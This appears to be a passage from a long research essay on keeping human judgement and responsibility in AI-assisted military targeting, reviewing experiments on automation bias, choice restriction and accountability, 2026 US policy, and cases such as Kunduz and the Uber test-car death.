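All these measures slow the operator down after the software has presented a target. Talbert argues that the decision may already have been made by then. If the software searches a city, highlights one building and filters out the rest, the commander never sees the alternatives and can only approve or reject that building. He calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

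A pause offers little protection against this. The commander could study the highlighted building for half an hour and correctly conclude that it is a lawful target, but still not know that the software had ranked a less crowded building second or given a low score to signs that the enemy had already left. Feeling fully responsible for her choice would not help either, because somebody else's software would already have narrowed her options to one.

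Talbert took part in a training exercise that shows how such a filter can fail. An AI system was searching video from a hotel for one member of the opposing team. He left by a side door in a simple disguise with his head down, and the system ranked that camera's video below other footage that seemed to match him better. Another sensor later suggested that he had left, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his slightly uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, and an enemy who knows what the software searches for can exploit it with decoys.

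Talbert proposes that doctrine specify what a system must show, such as competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. This takes more of the commander's time, and a list of 40 alternatives would be no use to someone with two minutes to decide. Two or three might be manageable, especially if one is to keep watching. Whoever writes the rule for selecting them becomes part of the decision. Talbert also doubts that any interface can protect judgement if commanders reward their staff only for speed.

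### Using AI to challenge a target

AI could also be used to look for reasons not to strike. The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", software that continuously tests each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It might find a similar strike that went wrong, or point out that an ally would object. The commentary argues that good oversight need not slow a force down if machines do part of it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, mentions a more modest idea from targeting experts, in which software could automatically compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

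Reviewers could use a challenger of this kind to choose which strikes get extra review. With a thousand strikes a day, 50 hours of extra review gives each target three minutes. If the software flagged a hundred of them, the same 50 hours would give each of those half an hour. That is a much better use of the time if most of the mistakes are among the hundred, but any mistaken strikes the software didn't flag would go ahead without extra review.

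The map check looks more promising than the general red team because it draws on separate evidence. If the challenger uses the same intelligence files as the software that proposed the target, it will probably repeat the same errors. For example, an old file that lists a clinic as a barracks would mislead both, but a recent public map might show the clinic.

As with alerts about civilians, operators may take silence from the challenger as approval. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, and a second AI would give people more opportunities to say it. Designers could test for this by feeding the system targets they know are wrong and counting how many the operators catch with and without the challenger. The proposal in War on the Rocks presents no test results, and it acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can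 use up the time the machine saved.

### US policy in 2026

American policy is moving towards greater speed. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to The Straits Times, the new text describes a human "in the loop" who initiates actions in current practice, and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. On the ten-level scale from the Tomahawk project, this would move people from approving the computer's proposals towards vetoing them or hearing about its actions afterwards.

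The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for what they strike, whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide any. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools that would give commanders options faster, and said the tools would not select or strike targets on their own.

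A separate 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not define "appropriate". Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the directive was still in effect. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed in September, so the directive's wording may have changed.

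Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot's history supports their view. For about 20 years, American air-defence systems operated under a similar rule that required "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

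## Leaving the operator a real choice: experiments with AI advice

An operator can read every screen and press the button herself and still have nothing to decide. Designers can cause this with good intentions, because hiding bad options from a busy person may save time and prevent mistakes. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) tested how far software can narrow the options before the person supervising it feels less responsible for the result. They used a delivery drone instead of a weapon and varied only the number of actions a person could choose from.

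### Ten emergencies

Faas and colleagues recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated drone flying itself. After about thirty seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as a failed camera or strong wind, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

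One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some of them, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. When it left two, the other was a mistake that people in an earlier study had often made. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up in more detail and reports other results from the same participants.

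In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and rated the responsibility of the system and its developer in the same way. The planned crash gave everyone the same outcome to judge. Without it, most people with one option would have had no crash to feel responsible for, since the AI had given them the right answer nine times.

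People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ. People with one option also saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. They held the developer no more responsible than the other groups did. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

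The group with one option also chose correctly more often and decided faster. According to the fitted figures in *Give Me a Choice*, they took about 2.9 seconds by the ninth emergency, while the other groups took about 3.5. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve speed or accuracy overall.

A designer could therefore remove some bad options without making people feel less responsible, but in this experiment performance clearly improved only when no real choice remained. Beginners may be an exception. In a further analysis, people with two options got the first emergency right about half the time, compared with about a third for people with six. This gap had closed by the ninth emergency.

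### What the planned crash cannot settle

In the tenth emergency nobody could have saved the drone, whether the screen offered one action or six. If people's sense of responsibility should match their real part in the outcome, those with one option judged their responsibility well and those with six felt too responsible. But those with six had no way of knowing that the crash was unavoidable. After each earlier crash they had received feedback on why their action failed, so they had learned that crashes came from picking the wrong action.

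The groups also had different experiences before the tenth emergency. Most people with one option had never crashed before, so they may have rated themselves less responsible partly because the AI failed unexpectedly after always being right. Faas and colleagues could separate this effect from the effect of having only one option by making the AI fail at different points, including in the first emergency.

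A manufacturer could exploit this result. If people feel responsible whenever they pick from several options, a weapon interface could offer two options, neither of which would prevent a death, and leave the operator blaming herself for it. She would then be in a moral crumple zone and believe the blame was fair.

The accuracy result needs similar caution, because Faas and colleagues built it into the design. For nine rounds, the single action the AI left available was always right, so people limited to it were bound to do better than people choosing among several. By the ninth emergency, people with all six options were right about 60 per cent of the time. An AI that left only one action and was right less often than that would have crashed more drones. An AI that was right 90 per cent of the time would still have done better than they did, but the person supervising it could not have corrected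 its errors.

Nobody's life depended on the drone, and the participants were members of the public with little or no experience of flying one. They rated how responsible they felt only once, for a single crash. After every decision, they also had to explain in writing which information they had used and why the other actions were less suitable. This may have kept them more engaged than a weapon crew that only has to click. Every group wrote these explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much difference they made.

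Removing choice may also have harmful effects that build up over time. Faas and colleagues also asked participants how free they felt to make their own decisions. People with one option felt less free than people with six, and the gap grew from 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first emergency to about 0.9 after the ninth. People with one option also found the task less meaningful. An experiment with ten short videos cannot show how an operator would feel after a year of confirming a computer's choices, but the trend is a reason to run longer experiments.

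Among participants with a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct decisions. People may decide better when the decision feels like theirs, but success could also have produced that feeling. Participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and someone who has just crashed it is less likely to agree that she can prevent crashes independently.

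### When refusal is a real option

Participants given only one option could reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard the option to reject as a pseudo-choice. They warn that designers may be tempted to add such choices to make human oversight look adequate.

An operator has a real choice if her options lead to different results, she has the time and information to judge between them, and she can act on her judgement. If the screen shows her options but any of these conditions is missing, the choice is nominal. By this standard, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a veto but lacked the information to use it well.

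A weapon operator who can only reject a recommendation can still have a real choice, although the drone supervisors' choice was nominal. If the officer watching the pickup truck refuses to strike, the man inside stays alive, at least for the moment. But her refusal changes little if the software immediately recommends the same strike to another crew. Her choice is also nominal if she sees only the panel that recommended the strike, because any reason she has to refuse this truck would then apply to every other truck.

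A choice between approving and rejecting can also leave out what the operator would prefer to do. She may want to wait until the truck leaves the village or to use a smaller weapon. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. Two were extremes, sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians or the reverse, and three were compromises. Before receiving any advice, 61 per cent of the cadets chose a compromise, which a screen offering only the two extremes would have left out.

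Military training may also affect how an officer experiences a refusal. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, compared civilians and officer cadets who could disobey an authority's orders. The cadets had a lower sense of agency than the civilians when they disobeyed, even when disobeying helped someone. The researchers suggest that disobedience is a more complex decision for cadets, who do not take full authorship of it. The study used implicit measures, like the intentional binding in Caspar and colleagues' shock experiments, so it does not show that the cadets would deny responsibility if asked. An AI's recommendation is also not an order, but if commanders treat it as the expected answer, a "reject" button may not be enough to make refusal feel like the officer's own decision.

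### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and his colleagues gave people in a simulated drone task two plainly different options, to fire a missile or to withdraw. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates received random advice from a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults worked online with one of three virtual robots.

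Each participant completed 12 trials. A trial showed eight aerial images in sequence, for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had. They answered once before hearing the robot's opinion and once after. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong and that the final decisions were theirs.

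The robot disagreed in half of the trials. When it did, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Participants' initial identifications were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and following it brought accuracy in the second experiment below chance. Making the robot more humanlike increased its influence only slightly.

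Many of the people who changed their answers remained unsure. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before they heard the robot and 48 after they adopted its view. They may have had sensible reasons to defer, since the online participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, and nobody learned during the trials who had been right. Similarly, an operator given software with an unknown record is free to disagree with it but has little basis for deciding when she should.

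Participants also committed to an answer before they received any advice, a form of cognitive forcing. Holbrook and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first reduced deference. Participants still changed their minds in most of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

Before the experiments began, Holbrook and colleagues showed all participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation caused by a drone strike, to make them take the simulation seriously. Because every participant saw the pictures, the experiments cannot show whether they made people more careful. The experiments do show that seeing such pictures once, at the start, is not enough to stop people from deferring to random advice.

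The pictures may also have made participants both more and less willing to kill, because the briefing explained that failing to kill enemies would lead to civilian deaths. Participants did show some reluctance to kill, as they were less likely to change their answer after first identifying the people on the ground as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore resist bad advice more when it is to kill than when it is to hold fire. They report how confident participants were but not how responsible they felt, so an operator who follows the robot's advice to kill might still feel entirely responsible for the death.

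### Cadets and officers with an AI adviser

Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, working with Caspar and others, have come closer to measuring felt responsibility in weapon operators. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave 31 Belgian cadets a battlefield task. The cadets saw a grid representing a radar screen, with 100 groups of ten allies and, in two thirds of the trials, one enemy. Leaving the enemy alone would result in five allied deaths, while attacking could kill any allies nearby. The system either gave no help, gave processed information about the enemy and the risk, or recommended a decision.

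Salatino and colleagues expected the cadets' sense of agency to fall as the system did more. In an earlier flight simulation, participants had shown a weaker sense of agency at higher levels of automation. In an experiment by Coyle and colleagues, a computer helped people point and click, and they kept their sense of control up to a certain level of help. That fits the delivery-drone result, in which people could lose several options without feeling less responsible. However, pointing at a target on a screen is very different from deciding whom to bomb.

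*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reports an experiment in which cadets received advice from an AI that was aggressive in one block of trials and conservative in another. Both kinds of advice lowered the cadets' ratings of their own responsibility, and the advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. Making the software more cautious might therefore save lives, but it would not stop operators from feeling less responsible.

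A follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), examined time limits as well as advice. Its participants, 36 cadets and officers with an average age of 26, played drone pilots and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In the difficult cases, attacking would eliminate enemies but might harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back might lead to allied deaths. After seeing a picture of the outcome, participants rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 to 100.

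| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No AI | 75.2 |
| AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was large. Advice lowered the average rating by about six points on a 200-point scale. Having almost four times as long to decide raised it by only about two and a half points, although the effect of time was clearer in the difficult cases. Participants were rating their responsibility for the decision rather than for the deaths, and even with an AI they placed themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end.

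Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. They attacked in about 60 per cent of the difficult cases, 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2 per cent of those where it was not. With 36 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The AI's advice would also have had little effect on the attack rate if it mostly matched what participants would have done anyway.

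A common worry about decision aids is that soldiers who can blame a machine when things go wrong will have less incentive to take care. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre attributes this view to pessimists. The Brussels follow-up partly supports it, since people felt slightly less responsible with an AI, but gives no evidence that they decided differently as a result. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative advice, the cadets' decisions did change, but the advice could have persuaded them directly rather than by changing how responsible they felt.

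*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, had cadets and officers decide whether to bomb a position, with or without advice from an AI and under more or less time pressure. The advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Five expert officers had first rated 128 scenarios so that the researchers could identify the morally difficult ones. Participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable decision when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

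Participants again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time. But they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. Seeing an error may remind an operator that the decision is still hers. If so, training with planted errors could help her feel responsible as well as teach her to check the AI's advice, but it would do little about errors she cannot see.

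Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) offers some evidence that training can affect how future officers use AI, reporting that cadets at the US Military Academy can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of it. Such training would help an operator use a real choice well, but it would not create one where the only alternative is a button that changes nothing.

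Longer experience with an adviser does not seem to make people immune to its influence. The American cadets with the five-option dilemma had spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

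The robot influenced 49 per cent of the cadets it advised, and the human adviser influenced 48 per cent. Only 21 cadets had the human adviser, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think that replacing the software with a staff officer would make an operator more independent. No group reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked to think again. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, so that people can weigh them before a single recommendation influences them.

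## Named sign-off, audit logs and personal identifiability

An operator with a real choice may still make it carelessly if she expects nobody to ask about it. Armed forces therefore attach names to decisions. Supporters expect people to check more carefully when they may have to explain their decisions, and some hope that an operator who signs for a strike will also feel that the decision is hers. Researchers have studied the first effect far more than the second.

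### Who signs for what

Several people would put their names to the strike on the pickup truck. In US practice, the officer who clicks "approve" needs the authority to engage, and the rules of engagement determine how senior she has to be. An intelligence analyst vouches for the identification of the man in the truck, and an analyst trained in collateral damage estimation vouches for the forecast of civilian harm. A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the strike would be lawful, but the officer decides and can disregard the advice. The crew confirm that they are aiming at the approved target, and must hold their fire if it becomes clear that the target is not military. These people often do much of this by radio or chat, so "signing" may mean saying two words on a recorded line.

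Each of these people vouches for one part of the strike and relies on the others for the rest. If the man turns out to be a plumber, the lawyer may have given sound advice on the facts she received, and the crew may have hit the truck they were told to hit. The officer signed for the whole strike, though she checked only a little of it.

American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A law can make someone responsible for a strike without giving them the time or information to decide well.

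### What the log records

An audit log typically records who logged in, what they opened, what they changed or approved, and when. Newer targeting software could make such logs more complete. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Lyngaas, the system can identify potential targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said this previously took eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand. If the work happens in one system, a single log could record each step from first detection to strike.

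Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, lets military staff question a language model about a battle and compare plans. In a promotional video quoted by Devitt, Palantir claims that the platform "generates a secure digital record of operations" and calls such capabilities crucial for reducing legal and ethical risks. Devitt objects that Palantir does not explain, in the video or the documents published with it, how an operator could check the model's output. The demonstration includes a "validation" option, but Palantir does not explain what it does. In Devitt's view, the marketing ultimately puts responsibility for decisions back on the people who use the product.

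Even a perfectly secure log may show only that someone clicked "approve" at 14:02. Before relying on Palantir's claim, a buyer could give an outsider the log of a finished exercise and ask them to explain why the staff chose each target. If the outsider could name everyone who clicked but explain none of the choices, the log would be of little use to the armed force except for assigning blame.

### What happens when people expect to explain themselves

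Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported the best-known evidence on accountability in 2000, from the simulated flights that Cummings cites. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the simulation and some related experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the students how to respond. The experimenters had explained that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

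In one related experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six false instructions. They still scored slightly better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

In an experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and obeyed fewer false instructions. Having to answer only for response speed or target tracking did not have this benefit.

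RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that accountability reduced automation bias when people had to answer for accuracy or overall performance. A commander who asks his targeting staff every evening how many targets they got through is instead holding them accountable for speed, and the quickest way to satisfy him is to approve whatever the software proposes.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a task closer to weapon use, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

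Professionals may respond differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulated modern cockpit and found that making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so the experimenters may have added little pressure. Weapon operators already work under a chain of command and the threat of discipline, so the pilots are a better guide to them than the students are.

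Telling people that they are responsible seems even less useful. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. In another of Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, nor did telling students during training that they must verify. Students taught about the specific mistakes people make with such aids obeyed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training.

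An armed force with an hour to spend on this problem should therefore probably use it to show operators how their software fails rather than to remind them whose name is on the approval. Such training takes no time during a strike, but it did not reduce the number of events that Skitka's students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

### When accountability makes people defensive

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that being accountable makes people think harder and more self-critically under particular conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, not only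 about the result.

Without these conditions, accountability can make thinking worse. People who know their audience's view tend to shift towards it. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Others choose whatever will be easiest to justify, which for an officer may be the software's recommendation. If she approves a wrong target that the software matched with 94 per cent confidence, she can cite that figure, but if she refuses and the man later bombs a market, she can cite only her doubt.

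Cummings describes earlier work by Tetlock in which people who had to justify their judgements relied less on whatever they had seen first. This suggests why the right kind of accountability might help against automation bias, since the first thing an officer sees about the truck may well be the software's match.

Military sign-off meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The officer knows in advance that she is accountable, and her superiors are well informed and entitled to question her decisions. But she usually knows that they want the commander in the truck dead, and any investigation will probably begin only after something has gone wrong. She therefore has reason to prepare a defence against one accusation, but little reason to examine decisions that nobody will challenge.

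An armed force could change this by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including refusals. Before either of them knew the result, a reviewer from outside the officer's chain of command would ask how she reached the decision. With a thousand strikes a day, reviewing one in 50 for half an hour each would take ten hours a day. Each review would take half an hour of the officer's time but would not delay the strike.

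### How many people should sign

Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Skitka reports one experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Cummings suspects that a computer can act as another member of the group, so that an operator passes some of the responsibility to it. She admits that researchers understand this much less well than loafing among people.

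Making each person's contribution visible can reduce loafing. In 1981 Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané asked people to shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. People shouted less loudly in a group when they thought nobody could tell how loud each of them was, but not when they believed the experimenters were measuring them individually. This supports recording what each person did, in addition to the name of the officer who approved the strike. But the experiment measured effort, and it does not establish that anyone felt more responsible.

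Two-person rules have a different purpose. The United States does not let anyone have access to a nuclear weapon alone, because one person might misuse it or make a catastrophic mistake. Requiring a second person helps prevent misuse even if both feel less responsible, because a rogue officer would need an accomplice.

It is less certain whether a second person catches honest mistakes. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in the flight simulation. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but one also flew the aircraft and the other also did multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many events and obeyed as many false instructions as the students working alone. They might have done better if the second student had had no other task, but second checkers in an operations centre are often busy too.

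Suppose an officer working alone misses one wrong target in ten. Two officers who checked independently and just as carefully would both miss only one in a hundred. But if each checked less carefully because of the other and missed three in ten, nine in a hundred would get past both, which is almost as many as one officer would miss alone, and the review would take twice as much of the force's time.

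If a second officer would only look at the same screen and consider the same question, one officer should therefore decide alone. A second person is worth the time when the main danger is misuse, or when she can check something the first has not. For the truck, the analyst might compare the number plate with the original report while the officer searches the street for bystanders. Each should record an answer before seeing the other's, and either should be able to stop the strike. The log should name both people and state what each checked, so that neither appears to have vouched for everything.

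### Kunduz: sixteen people punished

Careful records can also make it easier to blame the wrong person, a danger called the moral crumple zone. In two well-documented disasters, the people blamed did have some control.

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given its location to the US military. The crew had intended to attack a building the Taliban had seized.

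US Central Command published its investigation the following April. The aircraft had taken off early, without a normal briefing or the list of places that forces must not attack. Its electronic systems failed during the flight, so it could not send video or receive messages. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew continued to rely on the description.

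Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands, counselling and removal from command, and nobody faced a criminal trial. Central Command found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent inquiry, but none took place.

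The crew only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. They had no list and no working data link through no fault of their own. But they could have stopped firing, and their equipment pointed at the right building for part of the time. Central Command also punished people on the ground and in the chain of command, so the crew did not bear all the blame.

The larger gap was that survivors could not connect any penalty to a particular decision, because Central Command did not publish the names of the people it disciplined. Survivors also never learned whether an outside investigator would have found criminal recklessness. Named sign-off can make operators accountable to their superiors without making anyone accountable to the people they harmed.

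### The Uber test car

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her but kept reclassifying her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact and as "other" about a second later. The car sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The test driver's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

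Devitt uses the case to illustrate the moral crumple zone but wrongly writes that a judge found the driver solely liable. Devitt's source for this claim dates from 2019, before the driver was charged. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

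The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the accident. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent, and it criticised Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

The driver could have prevented the death by doing her job, so she had far more control than a Patriot operator with a bad display. But Devitt is right that Uber had made the job harder. In 2017 the company cut the staff in each car from two to one. The second person had watched for hazards, discussed them with the driver and written up problems. Without that person, the driver spent hours alone in a car where she rarely had to intervene, and decades of research on attention suggested that her mind would wander. She was the only person to face criminal charges,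 although investigators had found serious faults in the company.

### Recording what the operator saw

A fuller log could protect operators from some of this blame. It would record the approval, what was on the screen, which alternatives the software had left out, what equipment had failed and how many seconds the operator had. A reviewer could then ask whether a competent person in the same position could have made the right decision.

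The Uber investigation depended on records of this kind. The car had stored data showing when the software reclassified what it had detected and how late the alarm sounded, and a camera inside had filmed the driver. These records helped to convict her and expose the company's failures. The criminal penalties still did not match the investigators' findings, because prosecutors decided whom to charge.

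Logs also need to record the operator's workload. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives the example of a clinician whose AI system greatly increases the number of cases they handle. The clinician's formal responsibility stays the same, but the conditions needed to exercise it get worse. If a log recorded only names and times of approval, the entries for an officer's fourth strike of the day at 9 a.m. and her ninetieth at 5 p.m. would differ only in their times.

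Stanford Law School notes that AI agents can combine several decisions into one continuous sequence, so the chance to intervene may have passed by the time a person sees the result. The log should therefore mark the last moment when refusing would have stopped the weapon, so that a reviewer does not blame the operator for failing to act on something she learned later.

A record of what the software displayed could also help resolve disputes about AI's role in a strike. Lyngaas reports that some Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon whether AI was partly at fault for a US strike in February 2026 that hit an Iranian elementary school. According to Iranian state media, at least 168 children died. To judge whether AI was at fault, a reviewer would need to know more than the name of the officer who approved the strike, including whether software had proposed the school as a target, how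 it had labelled the building and whether anyone had seen a warning.

Storing all this automatically would take none of the operator's time, but it could still change how she works. She might open every image for a few seconds, without looking closely at any of them, because she knew the log would record that she had opened it. The armed force would also normally control the log, and could release the parts that incriminate an operator while keeping the rest secret. Giving her a right to use the full record in her own defence would make such selective release harder.

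Some people can escape accountability even when the log is complete. Devitt cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who identified four barriers to accountability for computers: the involvement of many people, bugs, the temptation to blame the machine, and companies that own software without being liable for it. A good log helps with the first three. It might show that a company's software misidentified a clinic as a barracks, but the company's liability depends on its contract and the law.

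### Whether a name makes anyone feel responsible

None of the accountability experiments shows that being named makes people feel more responsible, because participants may have made fewer errors just to avoid an embarrassing interview.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, came closer to measuring what accountable people feel. Wilkins found no existing measure of accountability, and so asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. With no authority figure present, forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and how well they scored, but not in how prepared they said they were.

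People can therefore behave differently without reporting any difference in how accountable they are. But Wilkins's question measured felt responsibility imperfectly. A player might feel prepared because she had taken the decisions seriously, or because she thought an interview about a game would be easy. With 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

Some evidence suggests that people who feel accountable are more careful. The airline pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although the accountability that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference. Skitka's students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility obeyed more of its false instructions (*r* = 0.66) and missed more events (*r* = 0.44). Both groups answered after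 their flights, so some pilots may have said they felt accountable because they remembered checking, and some students may have said they off-loaded responsibility because they remembered relying on the aid. The armed force also imposes the signature, which makes it more like the accountability that made no significant difference to the pilots.

Researchers could use a simulation to separate a sense of ownership from fear of blame. One group of operators would approve strikes under a name that only the operator could see, a second under a name sent to an inspector, and a third anonymously. All of them would then rate how responsible they felt for the deaths. If the private-name group gave higher ratings than the anonymous group, fear of an inspector could not explain the difference. If only the group with an inspector made fewer errors, fear of blame would be the more likely reason.

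## Battle damage assessment and after-action review as moral feedback

An operator can sign for a strike and never learn whom it killed, even if everything she saw beforehand was logged. She could find out through two routines that armed forces already have. Battle damage assessment is the official estimate of what a strike did. In an after-action review, the participants hold a structured discussion of what was meant to happen, what happened and why. Either could serve as moral feedback, because an operator who knows what her decision did to people may find it harder to think of it as just a click. Neither delays a strike, an advantage over most measures aimed at the moment of decision.

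### What the assessors look for

US analysts assess damage in three stages. They first check, usually from video or a single image, whether the weapon hit and what it visibly damaged. They then use more sources to work out whether the target still works, since a radar station with intact walls may have no working antenna. Finally, they assess how the loss affects the larger system, such as whether an air-defence network can still protect a city. These assessments help a commander decide whether to strike again.

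All three stages of battle damage assessment concern the target, so they can all miss that it was misidentified. In September 2015 the coalition fighting Islamic State posted a video of an air strike near Mosul and described the target as a car-bomb factory. The building was the home of Basim Razzo, who survived. His wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. An analyst who trusted the label could correctly report that the strike had destroyed the building and that nobody could make bombs there, without discovering that it was a home.

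Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal told Razzo's story in The New York Times Magazine in 2017, after examining the sites of 103 strikes in northern Iraq. About one in five of those strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in a few areas, so the rate may differ elsewhere, but the choice of sites alone can't explain so large a gap.

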